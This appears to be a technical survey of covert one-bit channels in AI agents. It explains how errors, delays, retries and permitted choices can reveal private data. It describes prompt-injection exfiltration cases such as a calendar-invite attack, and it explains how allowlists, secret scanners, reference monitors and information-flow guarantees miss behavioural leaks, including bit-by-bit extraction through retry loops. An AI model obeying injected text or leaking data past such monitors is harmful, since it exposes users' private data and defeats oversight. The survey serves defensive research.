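# Covert one-bit channels in AI agent systems: how errors, delays, retries and permitted choices can reveal private data

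## How an agent can reveal data it never sends

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, calls outside functions and acts on what they return. Companies connect agents to mailboxes, calendars, customer records and the open web, so the same program reads private data and deals with strangers. The agent can leak private data by copying it into a message. Less obviously, it can also leak data through behaviour that depends on what it has read. If it opens a web page on some days and not on others, or picks one stock reply over another, an outsider can sometimes infer private data from this behaviour, even though the agent never sent the data. The smallest such leak reveals the answer to one yes-or-no question, which is one bit of information.

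Computer scientists have studied such leaks since the early 1970s and distinguish two kinds. A covert channel is a path not meant for communication that a sender deliberately uses to pass information. If the system's ordinary behaviour gives information away without a sender's cooperation, the leak is called a side channel.

### The agent loop and a mailbox assistant

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic agent loop. An application sends the model the conversation so far and a list of the tools it may use. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request for the application to run a named function with arguments the model has chosen. The application decides whether to execute the call, appends the result to the conversation and queries the model again, repeating this until the model returns a final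 answer. An email or calendar entry that a tool returned early on is therefore still in the conversation when the model chooses its next action, and can affect that choice.

For example, an assistant might read an office worker's private mailbox and calendar, reply to outside senders and fetch public web pages. An outsider wants to know whether the calendar holds an appointment at a cancer clinic on Thursday afternoon. The assistant has instructions never to disclose calendar entries, and it follows them.

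The outsider writes about Thursday and includes a link to a page on their own website with directions to the clinic. The assistant opens the page only if the user has a reason to go to the clinic. Websites commonly log the addresses that visitors request, as OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out, so the outsider can find the answer in the log. An error, a delay or a choice between permitted replies can also reveal it. The outsider might propose a meeting at three o'clock, and the assistant might pass on the calendar tool's error rejecting the double booking. The reply might arrive half a minute later than usual because the assistant also read a letter it found from the clinic. Or the operator might have approved two stock replies, one accepting Thursday and one proposing Friday, and the assistant might send the second.

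None of the replies contains the word "clinic". The error and the stock reply show only that the hour is taken. A stranger learns very little from this, but someone who already suspects a clinic visit learns more.

### Prompt injection

In the clinic example, the outsider only writes an email and waits. An attacker can go further with prompt injection, which means planting text in material the agent reads to make it follow the attacker's instructions. This works because the model receives the user's request and the stranger's email as one stream of text and cannot reliably distinguish instructions from data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that a less privileged party tricks into using its authority on their behalf. Engineers can fix classical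 confused deputies, but the NCSC sees no such fix for language models and advises operators to reduce the risk and its impact instead.

A real case came close to the running example. According to The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026), researchers at Miggo Security hid instructions in the description of a calendar invitation. When the user asked Google's assistant Gemini about the day's meetings, Gemini wrote a summary of the private meetings into a new calendar event and gave the user a harmless answer. In many company set-ups, the sender of the invitation could read the new event. The flaw has since been fixed.

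The visible answer typically looks harmless in these attacks. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) reports 480 trials in which a malicious web page was designed to make an agent send out sensitive text from its context. The agent did so in about 89% of them, and checks on its visible answer missed 95% of the successful attacks. The agent used a small open model, had the secret in its context and received page text unfiltered, so the 89% describes an easy target. The miss rate matters more here, because it comes from checking only the answer the user sees and not the agent's actions.

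Both attacks moved the private text itself, so a defender who inspected every outgoing request and every new calendar event could have found it. With the late reply and the unopened page, the agent sends no private text for a defender to find.

### What a leak needs

A signal reveals private data only if three conditions hold together:

1. The signal varies with the data. If the assistant opened every link, or none, the visit to the directions page would say nothing about Thursday.
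2. An observer, meaning a party outside the permitted audience, can see the signal. A delay inside the operator's own network is harmless until it shows up in the time of the reply.
3. The observer knows how to read it. Half a minute means something only to a person who knows how long the assistant usually takes.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage*, measure much the same distinction. They follow private data through selection, assembly into the model's context, execution and observation. For each trial they list the set *U* of private items that the system selected for internal use and the set *V* of items an attacker could recover from what the system exposed. A large *U* with an empty *V* means the system used private data without leaking it. Agents with a memory store leaked nearly everything they had selected. Systems that look up documents leaked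 often but only partially, and for agents that use tools, leakage depended heavily on which outputs the attacker could see. These results support the second condition well. But the study counted items such as memory records and snippets, and a late reply contains no such item, so the results don't show how often behaviour alone leaks data.

A defender can try to remove any of the three. Removing the first completely gives noninterference, the property that changing secret inputs changes nothing an observer can see. Trying to remove the third is the least reliable defense, because anyone who writes to the same assistant every week will learn its habits.

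### Who influences the agent and who watches it

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) splits an attack into a source (a way to influence the system) and a sink (a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context). The Gemini attacker both sent the invitation and received the new event, but different people can do these two things. One party might plant text in a newsletter while another runs the website whose logs record the result.

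Data may also leak without an influencer. Costa and colleagues assume an adversary who cannot see the model's queries and answers but can tamper with untrusted data and observe the effects of certain tool calls. One such effect is a change in a site's visitor statistics after a public web search, which a user's own honest request can cause. They add that even when all the data is trustworthy, a model may misread the user or make a needless call, with similar consequences. Filtering out every malicious email would therefore remove the influencer, but an observer could still see the effects of the agent's tool calls.

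An agent can leak data accidentally or deliberately. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, which concerns computers that hold data at several levels of secrecy, describes a covert channel as typically a side effect of trusted software that works properly. The deliberate sender is usually a Trojan horse, an untrusted program that a malicious user has put into the system. In an agent, a model under prompt injection can play the same role, so the attacker doesn't need to install anything. Accidental leaks don't require a deliberate sender. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) lists timing, memory use, and input and output patterns as the behaviours that side-channel attacks on language-model systems exploit.

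An agent that leaks data deliberately can reveal more than one that does so by accident, because it can repeat a signal until it is readable despite the noise. Intent makes less difference to the rule the operator enforces. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that the same security requirements should hold whether a forbidden action results from outside manipulation, a model's error or a misaligned objective, and that the design should treat the model as untrusted throughout.

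### The confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) is the classic statement of the problem. Lampson imagines a customer who runs someone else's program, the service, on confidential data. Access controls can stop the service from reading anything the customer has not granted, but they do not stop it from passing the granted data to the service's owner. The customer can tell from wrong output that the service has done its job badly, but there is generally no sign when it leaks data. Lampson's confinement problem is how to constrain the service so that it cannot leak.

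He sorts the escape routes into three categories:

- *Storage channels* are places that the service can write and an outside program can read. Permanent and temporary files are the plain cases. File locks are a subtler one: a program that merely opens a file for reading blocks others from writing to it, and they can notice.
- *Legitimate channels* are outputs the service is supposed to produce. Lampson's example is the bill, in which the service could encode a few bits or tens of bits even if the customer restricts its form.
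- *Covert channels*, in his narrow sense, are those "not intended for information transfer at all", such as the effect of the program on the system's load.

The agent's signals fall into all three categories. Gemini's new calendar event was a storage channel. The choice between two approved replies and the request for a web page both use legitimate channels. The half-minute delay is a covert channel in Lampson's sense. The mailbox assistant therefore reveals most of what it gives away through actions that the operator deliberately allowed.

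Total isolation, in which the confined program calls no other program, would solve the problem, but Lampson dismisses it as impractical. It is even less practical for an assistant that answers mail. Lampson proposes masking instead, in which the caller determines in advance everything the program puts into its legitimate and covert channels. The supervisor enforces this, slowing the program down if necessary. Where masking would be too inefficient, he suggests limiting how much information the covert channels can carry.

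Millen's *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis* reports that the field later came to call both storage and timing channels covert, and to classify misuse of legitimate channels as information hiding. Millen also recalls first learning about covert channels just after he had proved that an experimental operating-system kernel satisfied the standard access-control model of the day. The proof was sound, but the kernel's designer explained that a secret process could still signal to a less privileged one by using up the disk quota.

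Work on agents also uses these terms inconsistently. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) calls a channel covert if the data is hidden in a message's content, and a side channel if the leak lies in timing, size, count, rate or order. By the test of cooperation, an agent that delays its replies on an attacker's instructions uses a covert channel, even though the leak lies in timing. Cooperation is the more useful test for a defender because it helps predict how hard the other side will try.

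### Seven kinds of signal

What an outsider can notice about an agent comes in a small number of forms.

| Signal | What varies | In the mailbox assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Success, error or refusal | The calendar rejects a double booking |
| Count | Number of requests or retries | The assistant opens three travel pages instead of one |
| Order | Sequence of actions | It opens the directions page before the sender's other links |
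| Timing | Delay before or between actions | The reply comes half a minute late |
| Size | Length of a message or amount of data fetched | The reply runs to two paragraphs instead of one line |
| Choice | Which permitted action it takes | It proposes Friday, using an approved reply |
| Silence | No action where one was possible | Nobody visits the directions page |

These channels differ in how reliably they work over a real network. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Liang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compared six of them, counting the presence or absence of a request as one class and leaving out errors. The researchers controlled a website that offered an agent four references, one of which matched what its task required, and they tried to infer the match from the requests that arrived. When a signal arrived, choice identified the right reference 93.8% of the time, presence 89.6%, count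 73.5%, order 67.9%, size 62.4% and timing 58.6%. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

Those rates exclude trials in which the agent produced no signal. When these are included, choice succeeded in roughly 93% of all trials, timing in 51% and size in 26%, since only 41.5% of the size trials produced a readable signal. Liang and colleagues also designed the pages to elicit the signals, so the owner of an ordinary website would see less. The ranking is still informative because a choice directly reflects how the agent interprets its task, whereas network delays, caching and parallel requests blur the other signals.

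An agent's silence is informative only to an observer who has reason to expect a response. If nobody visits a page, the calendar may be empty, the email may have been lost, or the assistant may have been switched off. Outcomes are easier to interpret because an error message often includes the cause of the error.

### Why allowlists and secret scanners pass them

Operators usually guard an agent's outgoing traffic in two ways, which Metere calls destination control and content control. A host allowlist controls destinations by limiting which servers the agent may contact. A secret scanner controls content by searching outgoing text for recognisable strings such as passwords, keys or card numbers. Both help. In tests by Lan and colleagues, domain allowlisting and redirect analysis protected far better than defences written into the prompt.

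Neither tool checks why the agent acted. Suppose the operator puts the outsider's website on the allowlist because the firm does business there. The visit to the directions page then goes to a permitted host and contains a public address, the same one for every visitor. The Friday reply goes to a correspondent the assistant may write to, in words the operator approved. A scanner can read all of both and find no secret, because the assistant reveals the information by sending this reply and not the other. Errors, retries and changes in order or length pass for the same reason. A late reply has the same text as a prompt one, and if the agent sends nothing, there is no text to scan.

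Attackers can also get around allowlists more simply, through redirects. OpenAI notes that many legitimate sites forward visitors elsewhere, so a link that starts on a trusted domain can end on an attacker's. OpenAI's safeguard for ChatGPT checks the whole address. An agent may fetch a page automatically only if an independent crawler, with no access to users' conversations, has already found that exact address on the public web. Otherwise the system tells the agent to try another site or warns the user before opening the link. This works well against private text packed into an address, because the crawler will not have found an address made up for one user.

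The directions page, however, could have been public for years. *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, calls the check a significant improvement but notes that an agent can still leak small amounts of information through its choice of public pages to visit. The blog had reported the original flaw to OpenAI in 2023. Metere accepts that some leakage also remains with outgoing messages, because an agent can always leak one bit by sending or not sending. He says defenders should measure how much the channels can still carry and reduce it until stealing a key or a customer record takes too long to be worth the trouble.

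## What formal security guarantees cover and what they leave out

Allowlists check where a message goes, and secret scanners check what it contains. Information-flow control records where each piece of data came from and checks who may receive anything derived from it. Its guarantees are theorems, so a defender can see exactly which leaks they rule out. The best-known guarantee for agents rules out copying private data to an outsider, but an agent can still reveal private data by leaving a page unopened or replying late.

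### Labels and taint tracking

A security label records how a system may use a piece of data. The simplest scheme has two confidentiality labels, L (low, or public) and H (high, or secret). Data may flow from L to H but not from H to L, which computer scientists write as L ⊑ H. When a program combines two pieces of data, the result gets their *join*, the least restrictive label that is at least as strict as both.

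Costa and colleagues also use labels that list the permitted readers. If the office worker and the outsider may both read an email, but only the worker may read the calendar, only the worker may read text derived from the email and the calendar. Separate integrity labels, T for trusted and U for untrusted, record whether a stranger could have written the data. Anything derived from untrusted data is untrusted.

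Taint tracking applies these rules while the program runs. The system labels its inputs, copies those labels to everything it computes from the inputs, and checks the labels before any data leaves the system. A language model complicates this because nobody can say for certain which words in its context shaped its answer. Costa and colleagues therefore cautiously give each answer the join of the labels on everything the model received.

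### Noninterference compares two runs

In *Nonmalleable Progress Leakage*, Cecchetti (2025) traces noninterference to Goguen and Meseguer (1982). One can think of it as a test that runs a program twice with the same public inputs but different secrets. The program fails if an observer can tell the runs apart.

For the mailbox assistant, the outsider sends the same email in two runs. In one run the calendar has a clinic appointment on Thursday, and in the other it is empty. The assistant passes only if it sends the same replies and requests the same pages in both runs. The replies must also arrive at the same time if the definition includes timing in what the observer can see, so a proof about message contents may not rule out leaks through timing.

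Now suppose the assistant behaves like this:

```
if the calendar shows a clinic appointment on Thursday:
    open the public directions page
```

The page's address comes from the outsider's email, and the request contains nothing from the calendar. But the website logs a visit in one run and not in the other, so the program fails the test. This is an implicit flow, in which the program's choice of action carries the information. A tracker that follows only copied data allows the request because the address is labeled public.

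*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) adapts the two-run test to agents. The test replaces a tool's result with neutral text and checks whether the agent would still make the same outgoing call. If the call changes or disappears, even though the original call contained no fragment of the result, the result had an "implicit control influence". This influence is hard to detect with label tracking because label tracking examines only the run that happened.

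### How FIDES checks a tool call

FIDES is the agent system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft to enforce label policies. Suppose the worker asks the assistant to check Thursday and, if there is a clinic appointment, to open the directions link in the outsider's email. The published algorithm would work as follows:

1. The worker's request starts the conversation with a trusted, public label.
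2. The mail tool returns the email, which is untrusted. Since that label is stricter than the conversation's, FIDES stores the email's fields in variables and shows the model only the variables' names.
3. The calendar tool returns entries that only the worker may read, and FIDES hides these too. To decide about Thursday, the model asks to inspect them. The conversation's label rises to "worker only".
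4. The model asks to open the link. The decision to make this call has the conversation's label, but the link keeps the email's label, which permits both the worker and the outsider to read it.
5. FIDES checks the call against the operator's policy. If the check fails, the algorithm aborts. Otherwise the tool runs, and its result gets the join of the labels on the call, its arguments and any stored data the tool may read.

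Costa and colleagues give two basic policies. Their confidentiality policy lets a call send an argument through a channel only if everyone who can read the channel is allowed to read that argument. The outsider can read the website's log and is allowed to read the link, so the policy permits the visit. It doesn't check the "worker only" label on the decision.

The other policy permits a consequential call only if the decision to make it and all its arguments are trusted. An operator who counts opening a page as consequential would block this visit because the link came from a stranger. The same link could pass both checks if it came from a trusted colleague who runs the website and the calendar also counts as trusted. The colleague would then learn about Thursday.

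### What explicit secrecy promises

The confidentiality guarantee that Costa and colleagues claim for this kind of tracking is explicit secrecy. Let *d* stand for the datastore, meaning everything the tools can read or write, and let *d*₁ ≈ *d*₂ mean that two datastores agree on all public data. In any run, the agent makes some sequence of tool calls. Let *g* be the combined effect of those calls on the datastore. Explicit secrecy requires that for every run starting from *d*₁ with effect *g*, and for every *d*₂ ≈ *d*₁,

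*g*(*d*₁) ≈ *g*(*d*₂).

The definition applies the same calls to both datastores, regardless of whether the agent would have made those calls if it had started from *d*₂.

In the run with the clinic appointment, *g* adds one visit to the website's log. It adds the same visit when applied to the datastore with the empty calendar, so the condition holds. In the run with the empty calendar, *g* does not change the log with either datastore. Both runs satisfy explicit secrecy even though the log reveals the appointment. A call that included the calendar entry in the address would violate explicit secrecy, because *g* would then write different addresses for different calendars.

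*An Empirical Study of Information Flows in Real-World JavaScript* (2019) describes the same idea for ordinary programs, where one keeps the commands that ran, drops the if-statements around them, and checks whether the remaining code leaks. It also uses an intermediate property, observable secrecy, which keeps the if-statements but empties the branches that the program did not take. Under observable secrecy, the visit to the directions page is a leak. The run in which nobody visits the page still passes, even though the absence of a visit can also reveal private data.

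Costa and colleagues state that their guarantee does not prevent implicit flows, including those through the order of tool calls, and that their formal model excludes timing and network packet length. The proof also assumes a deterministic model, one that always gives the same answer to the same input. The guarantee therefore does not cover most of the signals that the mailbox assistant gives off.

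They stop there for practical reasons. Noninterference, they argue, would essentially forbid any call with publicly visible effects after any call that may read secrets, so an assistant that had looked at the calendar could no longer answer a stranger's email. Explicit secrecy has already been used in TaintDroid, which tracks private data on Android phones, and in web browsers. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, agrees that noninterference is too strong, since it rejects a calendar assistant that tells people when its user is free, even though the user intended this. Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *GIF*, add that any word in a model's input may weakly affect any later word of its output, so requiring zero flow blocks nearly everything.

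These are good reasons not to require noninterference of a whole assistant, but they do not show that the remaining leak is small. Costa and colleagues call the information that escapes through the agent's decisions "limited", although explicit secrecy does not bound how much can escape this way.

### The case for a stronger guarantee

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, argue that agents can have noninterference. They designed a small programming language in which every value has a label and a program can copy or clear a conversation with the model. This lets programmers keep secret or untrusted text out of the conversations that lead to public actions. Their noninterference theorem, checked in the proof assistant Lean, covers every program in the language, including agents that write and run their own code. Because a model's answers vary randomly, the theorem compares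 the probabilities of outputs.

They object to FIDES's relaxations because, when the system lets a value through, an auditor cannot tell from the run whether the release was harmless or a leak. They also describe FIDES as having a noninterference theorem, but Costa and colleagues claim only explicit secrecy, which is noninterference for one fixed sequence of calls. That guarantee does not cover the clinic leak, which occurs through the choice of sequence.

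Their other evidence concerns CaMeL, a defence in which one model writes a program from the user's request and a separate model without tools reads untrusted text. CaMeL blocks an outgoing email if the decision to send it depends directly on a secret. However, it raises a variable's label only when an assignment to that variable runs. If a secret causes the program to skip an assignment, the variable keeps its old value and its public label, even though its value now depends on the secret. A monitor that follows only the current run cannot label skipped assignments, a problem that Garby and colleagues trace back to early work in the field by Fenton and Denning.

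Garby and colleagues built an agent with the stronger guarantee, noninterference. On the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection, it completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks off. It resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs. These results weaken the claim that noninterference is impractical, but they cover only one group of tasks. An assistant that answers meeting requests has to reveal something about the calendar, and somebody must still decide how much.

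### Leaks through stopping

As in most work in the field, Garby and colleagues prove *termination-insensitive* noninterference, which compares only runs that finish. *Reconciling Shannon and Scott with a Lattice of Computable Information* (2022) gives the example of a program that halts only when a secret number is zero or less. An observer who waits for it to finish learns something about the number, and termination-insensitive noninterference permits this.

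If the observer sees nothing before the end, whether the program halts reveals at most one bit. It can reveal more if the program produces visible output along the way. Suppose the assistant checks eight working hours in order, posts a public note with no secret content after each free hour, and hangs when it reaches a private appointment. If there is exactly one appointment and every hour is equally likely, the number of notes identifies the hour and reveals log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

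According to Cecchetti, Askarov and colleagues showed in 2008 that the leak can in theory be arbitrarily large in a single run, and that it becomes easy to exploit over many runs if the system restarts automatically after hanging. Agent software that retries after a time-out provides those restarts.

A stricter property, progress-sensitive noninterference, closes this channel by requiring the two runs to look alike at every point, including whether another output appears. Cecchetti explains that few tools enforce it because a program must either avoid loops that depend on secrets or produce no public output after one, which rules out much ordinary code.

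As a compromise, he proposes letting the program reveal that it has made progress at marked points, but only where an attacker cannot control the leak. His example is a phone app that shows nearby attractions while telling its server only the user's region. The app might hang because of a poor signal and hint at the user's location, which the developer may accept, but untrusted code that hangs on purpose to reveal the location is not acceptable. Under the same rule, a time-out in the mailbox assistant would be acceptable if a broken mail server caused it, but not if a stranger's email could trigger it at will.

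### Whether the security check can leak

Whether FIDES aborts a run can depend on a secret. Suppose the assistant has read the calendar and is about to acknowledge the outsider's email. The acknowledgement contains only text the outsider is allowed to read, so it passes the confidentiality check. But if the calendar shows the clinic on Thursday, the model first tries to explain the appointment in a separate message. That message correctly fails the check, the algorithm aborts, and the acknowledgement is never sent. The outsider can learn from the missing acknowledgement that something on Thursday was private. Explicit secrecy still holds, because the appointment isn't copied to the outsider in either the aborted run or the one that finishes.

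Labels can also depend on secrets when they change at run time. The formal version of FIDES guards against one form of this by labelling a tool's result according to everything the tool *might* have read, regardless of what it returned. The tested version labels individual fields and works out an email's permitted readers from its addresses. If a calendar tool labelled each entry separately, a private entry would raise the conversation's label and a shared entry might not. The policy would then block a later reply on some Thursdays and allow it on others, depending on the entry's label.

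Researchers encountered this problem in ordinary programs long before it arose in agents. *From Fine- to Coarse-Grained Dynamic Information Flow Control and Back* (2022) describes a monitor that restricts what code may do in a branch chosen using secret data, which gives a termination-insensitive guarantee. *Generalizing Permissive-Upgrade in Dynamic Information Flow Analysis* (2015) covers monitors that halt a program when such code tries to change public data in a forbidden way. It counts the halt as part of the one-bit leak that its security definition tolerates, and notes that programs with visible intermediate outputs may leak more.

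The formal FIDES algorithm stops at the first refusal to make a call. In practice, FIDES returns a tool message reporting the refusal, and the model can try something else. This is much better for the user, who still gets the rest of the task done, but it lets a secret-dependent refusal influence the agent's next visible action, and several refusals can occur in one run. The formal guarantee does not cover what happens after the first refusal.

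Garby and colleagues show that an attacker can recover a whole secret from CaMeL one bit at a time. CaMeL's flow tracking runs inside an ordinary retry loop that nothing tracks. Whether the policy blocked an attempt is one bit, which they would not consider remarkable on its own, but the loop lets the attacker try repeatedly and adapt each attempt to the last answer. Nobody has shown the same for FIDES, and AgentDojo would not reveal such a leak, because its attacks succeed only by completing a forbidden task.

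### Models that include the monitor's reply

Several papers from 2026 put a reference monitor between the agent and the world and specify how it responds. In *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026), the monitor either allows an action or denies it with a reason. The paper proves that allowed actions always satisfy the operator's contract, whatever the model proposes. This guarantee is valuable when an attacker controls the model. But a contract applies to one sequence of actions at a time, while detecting an implicit flow requires comparing two. The contract can therefore permit both visiting the directions page and not visiting it, even if the choice between them reveals private data.

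*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that can hold an action until more evidence arrives, as well as release or refuse it. The monitor notifies the agent of a refusal. The paper guarantees that nobody outside ever sees a refused action, but what the agent does after learning of the refusal may still be visible. The paper leaves covert channels out of scope.

Dongol goes furthest in treating the reply as a possible leak. His framework, PlanTERS, uses the proof assistant Isabelle and covers agents that fix a plan before they read untrusted content. After each planned call, the agent receives a value that shows only whether the monitor allowed the call. Dongol compares the agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor but never obeys injected instructions. The agent is *relatively secure* if an attacker can use it to tell two secrets apart only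 when some input to the reference agent would also let the attacker tell them apart. An agent that reveals the user's availability in an intended reply passes this test, but one that obeys an injected instruction to add a password-reset code fails.

He then varies what the attacker can see: the contents and order of the agent's visible calls, the step at which each call happens, or refusals as well. The verdict often depends on what the attacker can see.

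| Case | What depends on the secret | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Permission Probe | Whether the monitor allows a call to an internal tool | Secure, unless the attacker sees refusals |
| Call Approval | Whether an approved reply goes out one step early | Secure against an attacker who sees contents and order; leaks to one who also sees timing |
| Tagged Branch | Which of two public constants the agent sends | Leaks to both of these attackers |
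| Allow-List, with an injected conditional request | Whether the agent visits the one permitted page | Leaks to an attacker who sees timing; the weaker model does not report it |

Tagged Branch closely resembles the choice between two stock replies. Both messages are public and pass the label check, and Dongol notes that the program satisfies explicit secrecy. The Allow-List case shows why the definition of the attacker matters. The weaker attacker model compares only runs with the same number of visible calls, so it never compares a run that visits the page with one that does not, although a real website owner could easily do so.

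Dongol also proves that the agent is relatively secure against the attacker who sees contents and order if the monitor permanently withdraws every tool an injection could call as soon as the agent first reads untrusted content. This holds for any plan, as long as each injection makes a single call on a schedule fixed in advance. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) extends the approach to integrity and again stresses that the withdrawal must come before the first untrusted read. An assistant that has to reply after reading its mail cannot use this defence.

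PlanTERS excludes two cases that matter for one-bit leaks: agents whose model chooses every call as it goes, as the mailbox assistant does, and models that decide whether to obey an injection by looking at a secret or at the monitor's reply. It therefore does not model the feedback from refusals in FIDES. Relative security also ignores how much an agent leaks. In Dongol's example, a reference agent tells the attacker whether one guess at a secret is right. An injected agent that sends the entire secret still counts as relatively secure, because for any two secrets some guess would have told them apart. Dongol defines a stricter, *uniform* version that rejects the injected agent.

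### Measuring flow through the model

Štorek and colleagues take a different approach and try to measure influence instead of forbidding it. Their method, Geometric Information Flow (GIF), selects a passage in the model's input, slightly changes the numbers that represent it and calculates how far the probabilities of the next output word move. It expresses the result as mutual information, the amount that one random quantity reveals about another. The exact value is too expensive to compute for a large model, so they approximate the model near the given input by a simple noisy channel, for which

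*I* = ½ log det(*I*ₛ + *τAA*ᵀ).

Here *A* describes how strongly the output responds to changes in the passage, *τ* sets the size of those changes and *I*ₛ is the identity matrix. In the paper's example, a job applicant hides an instruction in a CV and the agent recommends the applicant, contrary to the hiring criteria. GIF attributes 82 bits of flow to the hidden instruction, 27 to the legitimate criteria and 16 to neutral text.

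An operator could use such a measurement to estimate how much a calendar entry influenced the choice between two approved replies, which a search for copied text cannot show. Štorek and colleagues report that GIF found nearly all the harmful flows in tests on three benchmarks. It also worked when they measured the flow on a model up to 200 times smaller than the one under attack, which matters to operators who cannot inspect their supplier's model.

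The scores do not measure how many bits an outsider learns. Someone who sees one of two possible replies learns at most one bit from the choice, however high the score. Lean has checked the proof that GIF gives an upper bound, but the bound holds only for small changes around one particular input. Replacing an empty Thursday with a clinic appointment is a large change, so the bound does not cover it. A high score is a good reason to examine a decision, but even when the score is low, the assistant might have acted differently with a different calendar.

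## How much information a yes-or-no signal can carry

The one bit that an outsider can learn from a choice between two replies may be very useful or almost useless, depending on the secret and on how the reply varies with it. Suppose the office worker's mailbox contains a random four-digit door code. The outsider cannot read the code, but can tell from the assistant's behaviour whether a particular statement about it is true. An outsider who chooses the statements well needs at most 14 answers to find the code, but one who chooses badly can need several thousand.

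### Entropy

In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), Shannon measured information by the logarithm of the number of possible messages. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit. Each additional bit doubles the number of possibilities, so a choice among *n* equally likely values contains log₂ *n* bits. The door code has 10,000 possible values, so it contains log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3 bits.

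When some values are likelier than others, the general measure is entropy,

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

where the sum runs over the probabilities *p* of all possible values. Entropy expresses how uncertain an observer is before seeing any signal. It is zero if the observer already knows the answer and greatest if all values are equally likely. If half of all owners left their door at the factory setting 0000 and the rest picked a code at random, the entropy would fall from 13.3 bits to 7.6.

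The outsider can find a random four-digit code quickly by asking whether it is below 5000, then halving the remaining range with each question. Thirteen yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2¹³ = 8,192 codes, which is too few for the 10,000 possibilities, but 14 can distinguish 16,384. An outsider who instead tests one value at a time, starting with 0000 and 0001, needs about 5,000 tests on average and may need 9,999.

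### Mutual information and capacity

Halving works better because its two answers are equally likely. Mutual information, which Štorek and colleagues estimate for passages in a model's input, puts a number on the difference. It is the uncertainty about a secret *X* before the observer sees a signal *Y*, minus the average uncertainty that remains afterwards:

*I*(*X*;*Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X*|*Y*).

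If the secret fully determines the signal, the mutual information equals the entropy of the signal. The first halving question therefore yields one bit. The first test of a single value gets a "yes" only once in 10,000 times, so it yields

(1/10,000) log₂ 10,000 + (9,999/10,000) log₂ (10,000/9,999) ≈ 0.0015 bits.

This is an average over two outcomes. A "no" rules out one code and gives the outsider about 0.00014 bits, while a "yes" reveals all 13.3 bits of the code.

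Channel capacity is the largest mutual information a channel can have over all probability distributions of its inputs. The single-value test has a capacity of one bit, although it reveals far less than that about a random code. For the careless owners, whose code is 0000 half the time, asking "is it 0000?" reveals the full bit. An operator rarely knows what an outsider already believes, so it is safer to plan with capacity.

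### The chance of guessing the secret

Mutual information is an average over everything that might happen, and an attacker may need only one lucky guess. Smith (2009), in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, therefore starts from the attacker's best chance of guessing the secret in one try. He calls this the vulnerability *V*(*X*), which is simply the probability of the likeliest value. *V*(*X*|*Y*) is the average chance once the attacker has seen the signal. Min-entropy leakage compares the two:

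leakage = log₂ [*V*(*X*|*Y*) / *V*(*X*)].

One bit of min-entropy leakage means that the signal doubles the attacker's chance. Smith makes his case with short programs that treat a large secret number in different ways. Scaled down to the door code, they look like this:

| What the assistant reveals | Mutual information | Chance of guessing the code in one try | Min-entropy leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
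| The whole code if it is a multiple of eight, otherwise only that it is not | 1.8 bits | 12.5% | 10.3 bits |
| Which quarter of the range contains the code | 2 bits | 0.04% | 2 bits |
| Which block of eight consecutive codes contains it | 10.3 bits | 12.5% | 10.3 bits |

Measured by mutual information, revealing which quarter of the range a door code is in leaks slightly more than revealing the whole code only when it is a multiple of eight. Yet the attacker is about 300 times as likely to open the door on the first try in the second case. The average number of guesses is just as misleading, because it falls only from about 5,000 to about 3,800 in that case. The attacker still has to search seven times out of eight.

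Smith points out that min-entropy leakage also has a weakness. It gives almost the same score to a leak that reveals the code only when it is a multiple of eight and a leak that reveals which block of eight contains the code, although the risks differ. If the lock allows three tries, an attacker gets in 12.5% of the time with the first leak and 37.5% with the second. If a wrong code sets off an alarm, the first leak may be worse, because the attacker knows when they have the right code and can stay away otherwise. Smith concedes that a single number can hardly describe all such threats, but considers one-guess vulnerability basic enough to start from.

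Later work lets the analyst specify what the attacker wants by choosing a gain function *g*, which scores each guess. *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (2016) describes this approach, called *g*-leakage. One gain function counts a success whenever the secret is in a set of guesses, as with the lock that allows three tries. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) cites the "miracle" theorem, under which no gain function can make a channel's capacity larger than its min-entropy capacity. For a yes-or-no signal, that capacity is at most one bit, so one answer can at most double the attacker's expected gain, whether the attacker wants the whole code, part of it or a shortlist that includes it.

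The two measures also disagree about the outsider's questions. By min-entropy, the halving question and the single-value test each leak one bit, since each raises the chance of a correct guess from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. They diverge once the outsider asks again. Smith observes that *k* tests of single values can sort the possible secrets into only *k* + 1 groups, whereas *k* halving questions can sort them into 2*ᵏ*. For a random code, the chance of a correct guess is the number of groups divided by 10,000:

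| Answers received | Testing single values | Halving the range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| 5 | 0.06% | 0.32% |
| 10 | 0.11% | 10.24% |
| 13 | 0.14% | 81.92% |
| 14 | 0.15% | 100% |

Smith says this raises concerns about how his measure behaves when an attacker combines several signals. Mutual information is more useful as a warning here because it is several hundred times higher for the first halving question than for the first single-value test. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* explains why both measures are useful. Shannon's theory concerns the limit of very many uses of a channel, while an attacker may see only one output or a few. Min-entropy leakage is therefore useful to an operator worried about a single unlucky disclosure, while an operator worried about someone who patiently keeps querying the agent needs to know how the leak grows.

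### Counts, choices, order and time

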